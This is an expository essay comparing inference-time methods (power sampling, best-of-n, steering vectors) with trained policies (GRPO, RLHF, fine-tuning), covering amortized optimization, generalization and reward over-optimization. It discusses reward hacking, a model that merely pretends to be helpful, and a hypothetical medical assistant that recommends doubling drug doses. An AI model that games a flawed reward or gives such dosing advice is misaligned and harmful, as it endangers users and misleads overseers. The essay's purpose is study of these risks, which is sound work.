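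Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They ran Karan and Du's power sampling at α = 4 on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, and trained a GRPO version of each for comparison. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than standard sampling, but the trained models scored about 10 or 11 points higher than power sampling. On AIME, a much harder competition on which they tested the two Qwen models, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the trained models led it by roughly 6 to 14 points.

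Part of the conflict between the studies comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' "standard sampling" already used a reduced temperature of 0.6, so their results should be compared with the 3 to 8 points that Karan and Du gained over low temperature, not the 11 to 25 they gained over the unmodified model. The sampler may also have worked less well on long responses. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in 16 blocks of 512 tokens each and kept the ten rewrites per block, although Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more rewriting. On AIME, the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. The sampler was probably still some way from its target.

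### A different reward is a different target

Even a perfect power sampler would not have reproduced the trained models, because GRPO's reward depended on whether the final answer was correct, while power sampling in effect rewards text for being probable under the base model.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one wrong answer 50% and another wrong answer 30%. With a reward of 1 for being correct and β = 1/3, the target gives the right answer 83% of the time. If the reward is instead the answer's log-probability under the base model, with the same β, the right answer falls to 2%, because the base model's most likely answer was wrong and sharpening makes it even more likely. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens the base model's existing tendencies, but not against the equivalence, because the rewards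 differed.

The medical assistant illustrates the danger, since its base model tells the user to double the dose 60% of the time, and at α = 4 that rises to 94%. Ji and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their method could sharpen a base model's biases or hazardous knowledge as effectively as its mathematics, so they recommend using it only on models that have already undergone safety filtering or instruction tuning.

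A proper test of this view would give the sampler the same reward that the trained model had. Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results come close to such a test. They drew 512 answers per AIME problem from Qwen3-4B and from its trained version, and estimated how often at least one of 256 attempts is right. The base model gets 61.6%, which is also what best-of-256 would score with a perfect answer checker. The trained model gets 19.8% with one attempt and 61.4% with 256. So with the right reward and a large budget, sampling from the base model does at least as well as the trained model.

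Where the optimization happens matters if good feedback is available during training but not in use. GRPO needed correct answers only for its training problems, and the trained model then works on problems for which nobody has the answer. Best-of-256 needs the answer checker for every new question. There is no answer key for the user with the tight chest, so best-of-256 would have to rely on a reward model's estimate.

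Another experiment in the same study is probably the best evidence for this view. Zhang and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on AIME. The base model generated the text, but wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, the system used the trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, without changing the base model's weights. The base model got most of the benefit of reinforcement learning by using the trained model during generation, much as Mitchell and colleagues' large model benefited from a small one.

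But the lesson had to come from a trained model. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate it with rules, such as inserting the word "Wait" at certain points, because the trained model often uses that word to stop and reconsider. With these rules, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

### Steering and fine-tuning inside the network

The equivalence of targets doesn't cover activation steering, so the argument here is mechanical instead. Much of a language model's computation consists of linear layers, each of which multiplies a vector of activations h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write fine-tuning and steering as changes to the same layer:

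(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb),

where m sets the strength of the change. Fine-tuning the layer changes both W and b. LoRA changes only W. Steering changes only b, because adding a vector to a layer's output is the same as adding it to the bias.

Xu and colleagues then varied m for all three methods on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They paired each prompt with two matched answers, one showing a trait and the other showing its opposite. They measured "preference" as the log of the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's. They measured "utility" from the total probability the model gave to both answers, as a stand-in for coherent output that stays on task.

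The curves had similar shapes whatever the method. Preference at first grew roughly in proportion to m, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and declined as the change grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues explain this by proposing that the later layers have learned to process activations from a limited region. On their account, a small change moves an activation towards the trait, but a large one moves it out of that region, and the later layers can't process it properly. Their formula fits most of the data with R² above 0.95, but it has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths and could probably fit other mechanisms too.

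Steering's best-known side effect, garbled text when the vector is turned up too far, also occurs when a weight change is scaled up too far. In practice, though, developers who fine-tune a model normally leave the strength m at 1, the value at which training balanced the new behaviour against everything else in the training data. Developers who compute a steering vector from contrasting examples have to choose m afterwards, and it is easy to choose badly.

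How the developer finds the change also seems to matter more than where it is applied. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the model classifies statements, some of which express psychopathic tendencies. Unmodified Gemma and Qwen both scored 50%. An untrained vector, made by subtracting average activations, scored 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen. Vectors trained by gradient descent scored 88% to 99%, and trained weight changes and LoRA scored 96% to 100%. The untrained vector did better on open-ended writing, where it clearly strengthened the traits, but it still trailed nearly all the trained versions. Comparisons of "steering" with "fine-tuning" often compare an untrained vector with trained weights, so they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of where the change is applied.

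Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that for small changes, to a first-order approximation, shifting the activations can reproduce most of what a weight update does to a block of the network, and that the best place for the shift is after the whole block. They put a small trained adapter there at every layer. Over six benchmarks and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the adapters came on average within 0.2 to 0.9 points of fine-tuning every weight, with about 0.04% as many trained parameters.

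These adapters do more than a classic steering vector, since the shift they add depends on the incoming activation. When Adila and colleagues trained a single constant vector per layer, the average gap grew to between 1.7 and 4.7 points. That is still small for such a crude intervention, but on one long-context task, Qwen 3 4B with constant vectors was nearly 12 points behind.

Adila and colleagues also prove that the two methods are not interchangeable. Each block adds its output F(x) to its input x and passes on the sum. Changing the weights that turn features into F(x) leaves x unchanged, so in the simplest case it gives x + aF(x) for some number a. Steering after the block acts on the sum, giving c(x + F(x)) for some number c. If a task needs 2x + F(x), the two methods can produce it together, but neither can alone unless the block can itself learn to reproduce x. They add that their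 first-order result may fail when the changes are large, which is where the loss of coherence sets in.

### Can the weights hold a steering vector?

If steering is only a change of bias, a developer should be able to save the vector v into the model and delete the steering code. This works when the layer has a bias b, because replacing b with b + mv gives the same output for every input as adding mv during generation, apart from rounding.

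Many current models, including Llama, leave biases out of most of their layers. The developer can add one with a small change to the model's code and one extra number per output of the layer. The vector generally can't be folded exactly into the existing matrix. That would require a ΔW for which ΔWh = v for every possible h, and no such matrix exists, because doubling h doubles ΔWh while v stays the same. If some linear combination of the activations has the same nonzero value on every input, ΔW can use that value as a bias and reproduce v exactly. Otherwise, ΔW can only approximate the vector's effect.

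A bias term also applies to every token, so it can't reproduce steering that the software adds only to the model's own replies, or only when a probe detects a problem, unless the developer builds that logic into the network too. But the view is correct for a constant vector at a constant strength, because embedded and external steering then compute the same function. Whether the embedded steering survives when users modify the weights is a separate question.

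### From tested inputs to all inputs

Most of the other evidence for the view consists of similar results on some set of inputs, such as benchmark scores or curves over a set of prompts. Inferring equal stability from these results requires assuming that methods that agree on those inputs also agree on all others.

The layer formula shows why a weight change and a steering vector can match on every tested prompt and still differ on others. Suppose an activation has the value 2 on every prompt the developer tests, and fine-tuning produces ΔW = 0.5. The weight change then shifts the output by 1, as does a steering vector of 1. On an unfamiliar prompt where the activation is −2, the weight change shifts the output by −1, while the vector still shifts it by 1. Testing on the original prompts would not reveal this difference. The example doesn't show which method is better, since that depends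 on whether the behaviour ought to reverse on the new prompt or stay the same.

The conditioning hypothesis has the same weakness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness might lead a model to predict either "a very helpful AI" or "an AI pretending to be helpful". Both conditions produce the same high-scoring answers in training, and they differ only in situations where a helpful AI and a pretending one would say different things. A prompt or a filter that selects on the same scores would leave the same ambiguity.

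Karan and Du's experiments include methods that nearly agree on one test but differ on another. For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling was 3.4 points behind GRPO on MATH500. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks far from the mathematics that GRPO had trained on, power sampling scored 62.2% and GRPO 56.1%. The split was larger with Phi. GRPO left its mathematics score almost unchanged at 40.6% but cut its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, while power sampling raised the programming score to 73.2%. The two methods used different rewards, so some of this gap may be unrelated to where the optimization happened, but it was not evident from the mathematics scores.

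## Why it might matter: a learned policy against a fresh search

If two methods can produce similar behaviour on familiar inputs but different behaviour on unfamiliar ones, a developer needs to know which to trust on the latter. Some people expect the trained model to be more stable, because a network tends to stay near its learned behaviour. Others expect the sampler to be more robust, because it works on the actual question instead of relying on what it learned from other questions. Both views depend on a distinction between direct and amortized optimization.

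### Direct and amortized optimization

A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move performs direct optimization, because it starts a new search for every position. A network that learned from millions of games and proposes a move in one pass performs amortized optimization, meaning that the computation used in training is spread over many later uses. This can make each use much faster. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) timed a network trained to solve one kind of statistical inference problem. It solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

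Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a forum post about AI safety, gives a formula for each:

direct: θ* = argmin over θ of KL[ q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ) ]

amortized: φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(θ*, f_φ(x)) ]

Here x is a problem and θ describes its solution. The direct formula minimizes over θ to make the distribution q fit the probability model p as closely as possible, and this minimization starts again for every x. (p(x, θ) becomes a distribution over θ only when divided by p(x), but this doesn't change which θ is best.) The amortized formula adjusts φ, the weights of a network f, to reduce the average error L over a dataset of problems with known solutions θ*. Solving a new problem then means computing f_φ*(x), with no further minimization.

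Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, write the same pair in the language of control as inference. Let J(π, x) be the objective from RLHF, the average reward on prompt x minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. Their pair then becomes:

direct: for the prompt x at hand, find the π that maximizes J(π, x)

amortized: find the weights φ that maximize the average of J(π_φ, x) over the training prompts

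The amortized version leaves out every prompt outside the training set.

Most real methods lie between direct and amortized optimization, and *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a 2023 summary of the post, suggests treating the two as ends of a spectrum. Planning with the exact rules of a game is at the direct end. Best-of-n is close to it, although its drafts come from a learned model. It also resembles some of the planning algorithms that Millidge and colleagues classify. The cross-entropy method keeps the plans whose reward passes a threshold, much as best-of-n keeps the top draft, while MPPI weights plans by their exponentiated reward, as soft best-of-n does. Guided decoding is further along the spectrum because its prefix scorer has learned to estimate what a search would find. A trained policy is at the amortized end. Amos calls such a model fully amortized because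 it doesn't use the objective after training, and calls a model that still does semi-amortized.

### The argument that a learned mapping is safer

Millidge's post argues that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct ones. The argument concerns future AI systems far more powerful than a medical chatbot, but its premises would also support the view that training is more stable:

1. Given enough computing power, a search can behave in ways that differ arbitrarily from anything the system did before.
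2. A learned mapping copes with new situations only as well as its network generalizes, and networks almost certainly cannot generalize accurately to inputs arbitrarily far from their training data.
3. More computing power makes a learned mapping a better model of the solutions in its training data. If those solutions give little probability to dangerous behaviour, this improves safety.
4. The performance of such models follows regular scaling laws, so developers can, at least in theory, characterize behaviour on new inputs before release, and it is likely to stay close to earlier behaviour.

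The claim about search is true of a chess engine, but for language models it depends on the sampler. Best-of-n can return an answer only if one of the n drafts contains it, so it cannot multiply any answer's probability by more than n. If the base model writes an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most once in 62,500. Reward training has no such cap, and with a high enough reward and a small enough β it can make the same answer almost certain. Searching in blocks can raise the cap far above n. A system that picks the best of four continuations at each of twenty points can multiply an answer's probability by up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, which is no limit in practice. QAlign and soft best-of-n differ from these methods because a larger budget brings them closer to a fixed target. Millidge's description therefore fits an open-ended search for the highest score better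 than it fits sampling in general.

The limited reach of networks is a good reason to expect fewer unforeseen feats from a learned mapping, but not fewer mistakes. This limit on competence should reassure someone worried about a machine discovering powerful plans nobody foresaw. But it is a problem for a developer who wants one particular behaviour to persist, because that requires the network to generalize well. If the medical assistant's caution doesn't carry over to Welsh, for example, the assistant may go back to answering like the base model, or do worse.

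The argument also assumes that the learned mapping doesn't contain a search. Millidge raises the possibility that it does, but thinks a powerful search would be hard to build within a single pass of a current network, because the pass has a fixed length and no loops. One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a search requires. Another pointed out that language models do have a loop, since each token they write becomes part of the input to the next pass. A third thought that training on a huge scale could produce rules of thumb that look like the pursuit of a goal but involve no search.

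An older experiment shows that training can produce at least the outward signs of planning. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a network on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no planning algorithm and no model of the game, yet it solved 99% of the test levels, against 84% for a network designed to imagine future moves. It solved considerably more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour and didn't identify a search inside the network. Their network repeated its computation three times per move, so it had the loops that Millidge thought were missing. But a language model that writes out its reasoning before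 answering has a loop too, so we can't assume that a trained model doesn't search.

Other commenters disagreed that modelling a distribution is inherently benign. Almost any system can be described as modelling some distribution, so the safety has to come from what the distribution contains. In RLHF, the model generates the answers it learns from. If it produces a bad answer that the reward model scores highly, training reinforces that answer, just as a search would select it. One commenter doubted that removing such solutions from the training data would be any easier than pruning them from a search. In the earlier example at β = 1, the more accurately a model matches the target distribution, the closer it comes to telling 28% of users to double their tablets.

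The premise about predictability is probably the weakest. Scaling laws describe how average error falls on data like the training data. A commenter asked why they should yield precise predictions about unfamiliar inputs, when nobody can list all the ways an input might be unfamiliar. For example, average error could fall steadily while the assistant's caution in Welsh got worse.

So the argument gives some reason to prefer a learned policy to a very powerful, open-ended planner. It gives much less reason to expect a trained assistant to stay cautious on strange prompts more reliably than a sampler that picks among sixteen drafts.

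### The amortization gap

People who favour fresh optimization start from the fact that a learned mapping is only approximately right, even on the problems in its training set. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this error in a type of image model. An encoder network takes in an image and outputs a distribution over the hidden variables that might explain it. A slower procedure can instead optimize that distribution separately for each image. Cremer and colleagues split the encoder's total shortfall into two parts:

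log p(x) − L[q] = (log p(x) − L[q*]) + (L[q*] − L[q])

L is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability the model gives to image x, and a better distribution makes the bound tighter. The encoder outputs q, while q* is the best distribution of the same type for that image. The approximation gap, log p(x) − L[q*], exists because the allowed type of distribution is too simple. The amortization gap, L[q*] − L[q], exists because one network has to produce q for every image.

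| Training images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap grew fastest as the images became more complex. A larger encoder reduced it from 4.22 to 3.09 nats on images of clothing. These gaps were measured on training images, so they don't include any additional error from unfamiliar inputs.

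A trained language model has a similar gap, equal to β times its KL divergence from the target distribution. Suppose the model gives the three answers about blood-pressure tablets probabilities of 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24, while the target probabilities at β = 1 are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The gap is 0.04. If the user asks in Welsh and the model answers exactly like the base model, the gap rises to 0.27. Training puts no upper limit on the gap for prompts outside the training set, whereas a sampler can reduce it on any prompt by running longer.

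Small gaps on familiar problems may not matter much, though. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) measured the amortization gap in policies that control simulated robots. Closing the gap barely changed how well a finished policy performed. It mattered more during training, when better actions helped the robot explore useful situations. This weakens the case for search on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't show how large the gap becomes on unusual ones.

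Marino and colleagues describe another limitation that bears more directly on stability. An ordinary policy network cannot adapt to a new objective because it receives feedback from the objective only during training. They built an alternative that receives the objective's gradient repeatedly while choosing an action. When they replaced the estimate of future reward with a different kind of estimate, this network immediately matched an agent that had trained with the new one.

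The medical assistant's developer would face the same difference if clinicians changed their advice about a drug. An updated reward model would change a best-of-n system's answers the same day, while a trained policy would need more training. That speed is convenient if the update is right, but if someone introduces a mistake into the reward model, it also affects the best-of-n system the same day and leaves the trained policy unchanged. Marino and colleagues also found that stronger optimizers exploit errors in a value estimate more.

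Optimizing every case fully can be harmful when data are scarce. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) made the encoder in an image model less flexible, for instance by adding noise to its input during training. This pushed it towards treating similar images similarly. On unseen handwritten digits, the total shortfall fell from 8.54 to 6.34 nats, and the image model gave the new images higher probability. On unseen handwritten characters from many alphabets, the image model again gave the new images higher probability, but the shortfall didn't improve.

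Something similar might happen with language models. A policy that uses the same weights for thousands of questions about drugs can't easily fit a quirk in the reward model's score for one question, but a search on that question alone can. This is only an analogy, since Shu and colleagues studied image models that were learning at the same time as their encoders.

### What happens when planners meet new mazes

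Planning experiments test this more directly, because researchers can change a maze and see which agents can still solve it. The results of two well-known studies appear to conflict.

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one planner with five methods that learn a policy. All six learned from recorded movements, without rewards, in simple worlds seen from above. The planner learned to predict how a movement would change the scene. To reach a goal, it searched for a sequence of movements whose predicted results came close to the goal, made one movement, then searched again.

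With plenty of good data from a fixed pair of rooms, the planner had the lowest success rate of the six methods, 79.6%, against 86% to 100% for the learned policies. But after training on data from only a handful of mazes, the planner could solve mazes with new layouts, while the learned policies failed. It could also take on a different task without retraining. When the researchers reversed the sign of its objective, it avoided a location it would otherwise have approached.

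Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, were much less positive about planning at test time. They studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. Across eight tasks, including Go, Atari games and simulated robots, letting the trained agent search while acting added only 9.7 percentage points to the median score, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero 100%. Scores rose little on most tasks, but a lot on Go and one of the robot tasks.

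They then trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man, and tested them on new ones. Searching improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulated continuations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Errors in the learned model of the game could explain the drop, so the researchers also let the search use the real game simulator. Searching with the simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off well below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved, and started to fall at 3,125 simulations.

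The search failed even with a perfect model of the game because it also depends on a learned policy, which suggests moves to explore, and a learned value function, which estimates how good a position is when the search stops. If neither generalizes to the new maze, searching further mostly gives their errors more influence. Hamrick and colleagues add that if both generalize, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model at all.

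This probably accounts for much of the disagreement with Sobal and colleagues, whose planner scored each imagined position by its distance from the goal in a learned representation. That measure still worked when the walls moved, whereas MuZero's value function had learned the values of positions in particular mazes. The studies also differ in other ways. For example, Minipacman has ghosts that move at random, while Sobal and colleagues' agent only had to get past walls.

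A learned objective can transfer to new situations, at least when the change is as modest as a moved wall. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) describes a learned correction to a planner's objective, which is its estimate of how far each position is from a goal. The researchers trained the correction on a single layout with one wall and one doorway, then moved both to make four new layouts and chose four new goals in each. In all 16 cases, the corrected estimate ranked pairs of positions more accurately than the original. The test looked only at the estimates, and a better ranking doesn't guarantee that a planner reaches the goal.

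### Whether the policy or the objective generalizes better

The two views differ mainly on which learned component will still work on an unfamiliar input. A trained policy depends on its learned behaviour carrying over, while a search works only if the objective still scores candidates sensibly and at least one of them is a good answer.

Suppose someone asks the medical assistant, in Welsh, whether to double their dog's heart tablets, and neither the policy nor the reward model has trained on anything similar. The base model again recommends doubling the dose 60% of the time, keeping to the dose 30%, and keeping to the dose and getting help 10%.

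Suppose first that the reward model correctly gives these answers 0, 1 and 2 points, but the policy's training didn't carry over. The policy then answers like the base model and gives the reckless advice 60% of the time. Best-of-16 gives that advice only if all sixteen drafts contain it, which happens about 3 times in 10,000.

Now suppose the reward model scores the Welsh answers wrongly, giving them 2, 1 and 0 points, while the policy has kept the caution it learned in English. If the policy learned that caution at β = 0.5, it gives the reckless advice about 7% of the time. Best-of-16 gives the reckless advice whenever at least one of the 16 drafts contains it, which is almost always.

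| What carries over to the Welsh question | Trained policy | Best-of-16 from base model | Best-of-16 from trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's judgment only | 60% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| The policy's caution only | 7% | over 99.99% | 70% |

*Share of answers that recommend doubling the dose.*

The faulty reward model doesn't harm the trained policy here, even if the same model supplied the rewards during training. Training used only its scores on English questions, which were good. Best-of-n needs new scores for every question, so the reward model's mistakes can affect its answers to Welsh questions, where nobody has checked the scores.

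How likely each case is depends partly on the kind of objective. There is a strong case that fresh optimization is more robust when the objective is exact. The rules of chess apply equally well to a position no one has seen, and a test suite can check a strange program as reliably as an ordinary one. But a reward model trained on limited data, often starting from a similar language model, can have the same blind spots as the policy, so both may fail on the same sufficiently odd prompt.

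A commenter under Millidge's post asked for a test of this in language models that would compare how well a reward model generalizes with how well two systems built on it generalize, one trained by RLHF and the other picking the best of several drafts. The commenter noted that a system that does badly on new prompts may have over-optimized a slightly wrong reward or generalized badly, and that telling the two apart requires a score that is reliable on those prompts.

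### Hybrids and distillation

Few strong systems rely on only one kind of optimization. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, runs a tree search that uses a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned value function to evaluate positions. Applying best-of-n to an RLHF-trained model also combines training with inference-time optimization.

Besides saving time, the policy in such a system can keep the search away from moves whose value is poorly estimated. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which tries every move instead of following the policy's suggestions. Performance collapsed, even with the real game simulator. Their explanation is that the value function is least accurate for moves the policy would rarely make, and breadth-first search evaluates those moves too. In the table above, drawing drafts from the cautious policy similarly reduces the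 damage from a faulty reward model, though 70% of the answers are still reckless.

Harder problems can make a search depend more on what the system has learned. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) reports that, for planners that look 25 steps ahead, a learned starting suggestion became more important when the distance to the goal increased from 25 to 50 steps without any increase in search. A medical assistant that has to answer within seconds also has limited time to search, so its answers to difficult questions may depend heavily on its first few drafts.

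Another way to combine the two is to search only when the learned answer looks poor. Amos suggests checking a network's solutions and passing the bad ones to a slower solver. This works well for many mathematical problems, where a quick calculation shows how far a solution is from optimal, but the medical assistant would have to use its reward model for the check. With the sound reward model, the system would catch the reckless replies and replace nearly all of them. If the reward model were the faulty one, the system would keep the reckless replies and search for reckless replacements for the cautious ones.

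Developers can also train the results of search back into the weights. In distillation, they run best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning answers. Game-playing systems repeat this in a loop, where a better policy guides the next search and that search produces better training data. The trained model can keep much of the benefit of search. On a scale where full MuZero scores 100%, Hamrick and colleagues' agents reached a median of 46.7% when training looked only one step ahead. Agents trained with the full search reached 90.3%, even though they did no searching at test time.

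After distillation, the behaviour comes from a learned policy, whatever method first found the answers. If the training prompts included no questions in Welsh, the distilled model has to generalize to Welsh like any other trained model, although the original search could have worked on Welsh questions directly. The distilled model also keeps any mistakes the reward model made on the training prompts, even if the developer later fixes or deletes the reward model. Comparing a best-of-n system with a model distilled from its answers would be one of the cleaner tests of the two views, because the behaviour of both would come from the same reward model and the same search.

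## What a flawed reward does to each method

Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from the medical assistant's base model is dangerous because it explains, in a calm and well-organized style, how to double the dose. The reward model overrates that style, so it gives this answer 5 points and every other answer 0.

Best-of-n returns the dangerous answer if at least one draft contains it, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A policy trained exactly to the reward-tilted distribution gives it with probability

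0.001 · exp(5/β) / (0.001 · exp(5/β) + 0.999).

| Method | Share of dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% |
| Trained policy, β = 1 | 13% |
| Trained policy, β = 0.5 | 96% |

Either method can be worse, depending on its settings. Training at β = 1 carries about the same risk here as best-of-138. Raising the score from 5 to 10 would not change the best-of-n figures, because best-of-n uses only the ranking, but it would raise the trained policy's share at β = 1 from 13% to 96%. A sampler that converges on the tilted distribution, such as QAlign's chain, would also approach 96%, so this weakness comes from the target distribution rather than from training.

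### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a measure of true quality that they could use millions of times, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model's answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

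With both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. If the formulas hold at large enough KL divergences, the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the KL divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Policy size mattered less, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion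 parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so the reward-tilted distribution was not their target. When Gao and colleagues added the penalty, it raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

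Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods well when quality was measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain the fall in true quality under best-of-n as a winner's curse. The highest-scoring draft has often been scored too high, just as the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. They prove that, under some technical conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. A developer with an independent measure of quality can therefore search for the best n, which is what the paper's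 HedgeTune algorithm does.

The location of the reward model's errors determines which of these curves appears. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) calculates an example with five possible answers, whose true quality averages 0.31 under the base model. One flawed reward overrates two rare, poor answers. With this reward, best-of-n raises average quality to 0.68 with eight drafts, but by 100 drafts it has fallen below 0.31. Average quality under the reward-tilted distribution peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the smallest β Wahi tried. The other flawed reward overrates a worthless answer that the base model already gives half the time, and both methods then lower quality from the start.

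A more recent study relates the peak to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise average true quality by no more than about

σ · √(2 · min(K, log M)),

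leaving out a factor for how much comparisons on one prompt reveal about another. Once K exceeds log M, the data contain too little information to support any further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The exact shape is less certain, because log M fitted the smallest proxy's results almost as well. The pattern was nearly the same for best-of-n and reward tilting. However, the researchers simulated the tilted policy by reweighting 8,192 base-model answers per prompt instead of training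 one. Their result therefore shows that two ways of selecting answers have similar limits, but a trained network might behave differently.

### Does equal KL divergence mean equal danger?

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to match the two methods before comparing their risks. At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved quality less and over-optimized less than best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moves the model in many ways that have no effect on the score. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites other results in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than KL-regularized reinforcement learning at a given KL divergence.

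The methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score peaked higher than best-of-n's. These experiments therefore don't support the idea that reinforcement learning always exploits a flawed reward more than best-of-n does.

Safety researchers debated the same issue on the Alignment Forum in December 2022. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, wrote that RLHF did not seem worse than other ways of getting a model to use its abilities helpfully. A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Human judges reward signs of quality, such as an answer that looks well reasoned, and in ordinary text such answers also tend to be coherent. Davidad argued that filtering the base model's drafts keeps this correlation, whereas reinforcement learning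 can break it by making answers look better reasoned without making them more coherent.

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, described the worry using two correlated quantities, here called the score and the truth. If each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, the best score in 1,000 drafts averages about 3.24, and the truth of that draft averages about 1.62. A change to the weights could instead raise the average score to 3.24 and leave the average truth at 0. Jenner's point was that the same amount of optimization can have different results depending on what changes inside the model.

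However, the KL penalty discourages raising the score without raising truth. Raising the score alone requires 7.0 nats of KL divergence, while raising both in the usual proportion requires only 5.3. The reward-tilted distribution therefore keeps the correlation between them, much as filtering does. This supports Buck's reply that, with a KL penalty, we can't say which method is worse without further assumptions about how the score relates to true quality. But this result applies only if training gets close to the reward-tilted distribution.

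Sam Marks described a model that divides its effort among a part that makes text both true and persuasive, a part that makes it only true, and a part that makes it only persuasive. If the last part adds the most persuasiveness for the effort, training for persuasiveness puts all the effort there and truth is lost, whereas filtering for persuasiveness preserves some truth. Paul Christiano replied that, with a KL penalty, such a mismatch between training and filtering arises only because this model cannot represent the target. Marks doubted that his example explains over-optimization in practice, since best-of-n over-optimizes too.

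Other commenters saw weaknesses in filtering. Rohin Shah expected filtering to have more trouble with extreme outputs, because it can reach a high score only by drawing stranger and stranger drafts. LawrenceC noted that trained policies sometimes write sentences more than 30 nats from the base model, which would take about 10¹³ drafts to find by sampling. Nobody will run such a search, but LawrenceC saw no clear reason why it would be safer than training.

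LawrenceC also gave an example in which reward tilting is clearly worse. A million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. A filter that accepts any sentence scoring above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 samples. The tilted distribution returns it less than half the time only if β is above roughly 7,200. At that setting the best normal sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the reward has almost no useful effect. Capping the reward at 100 would prevent this.

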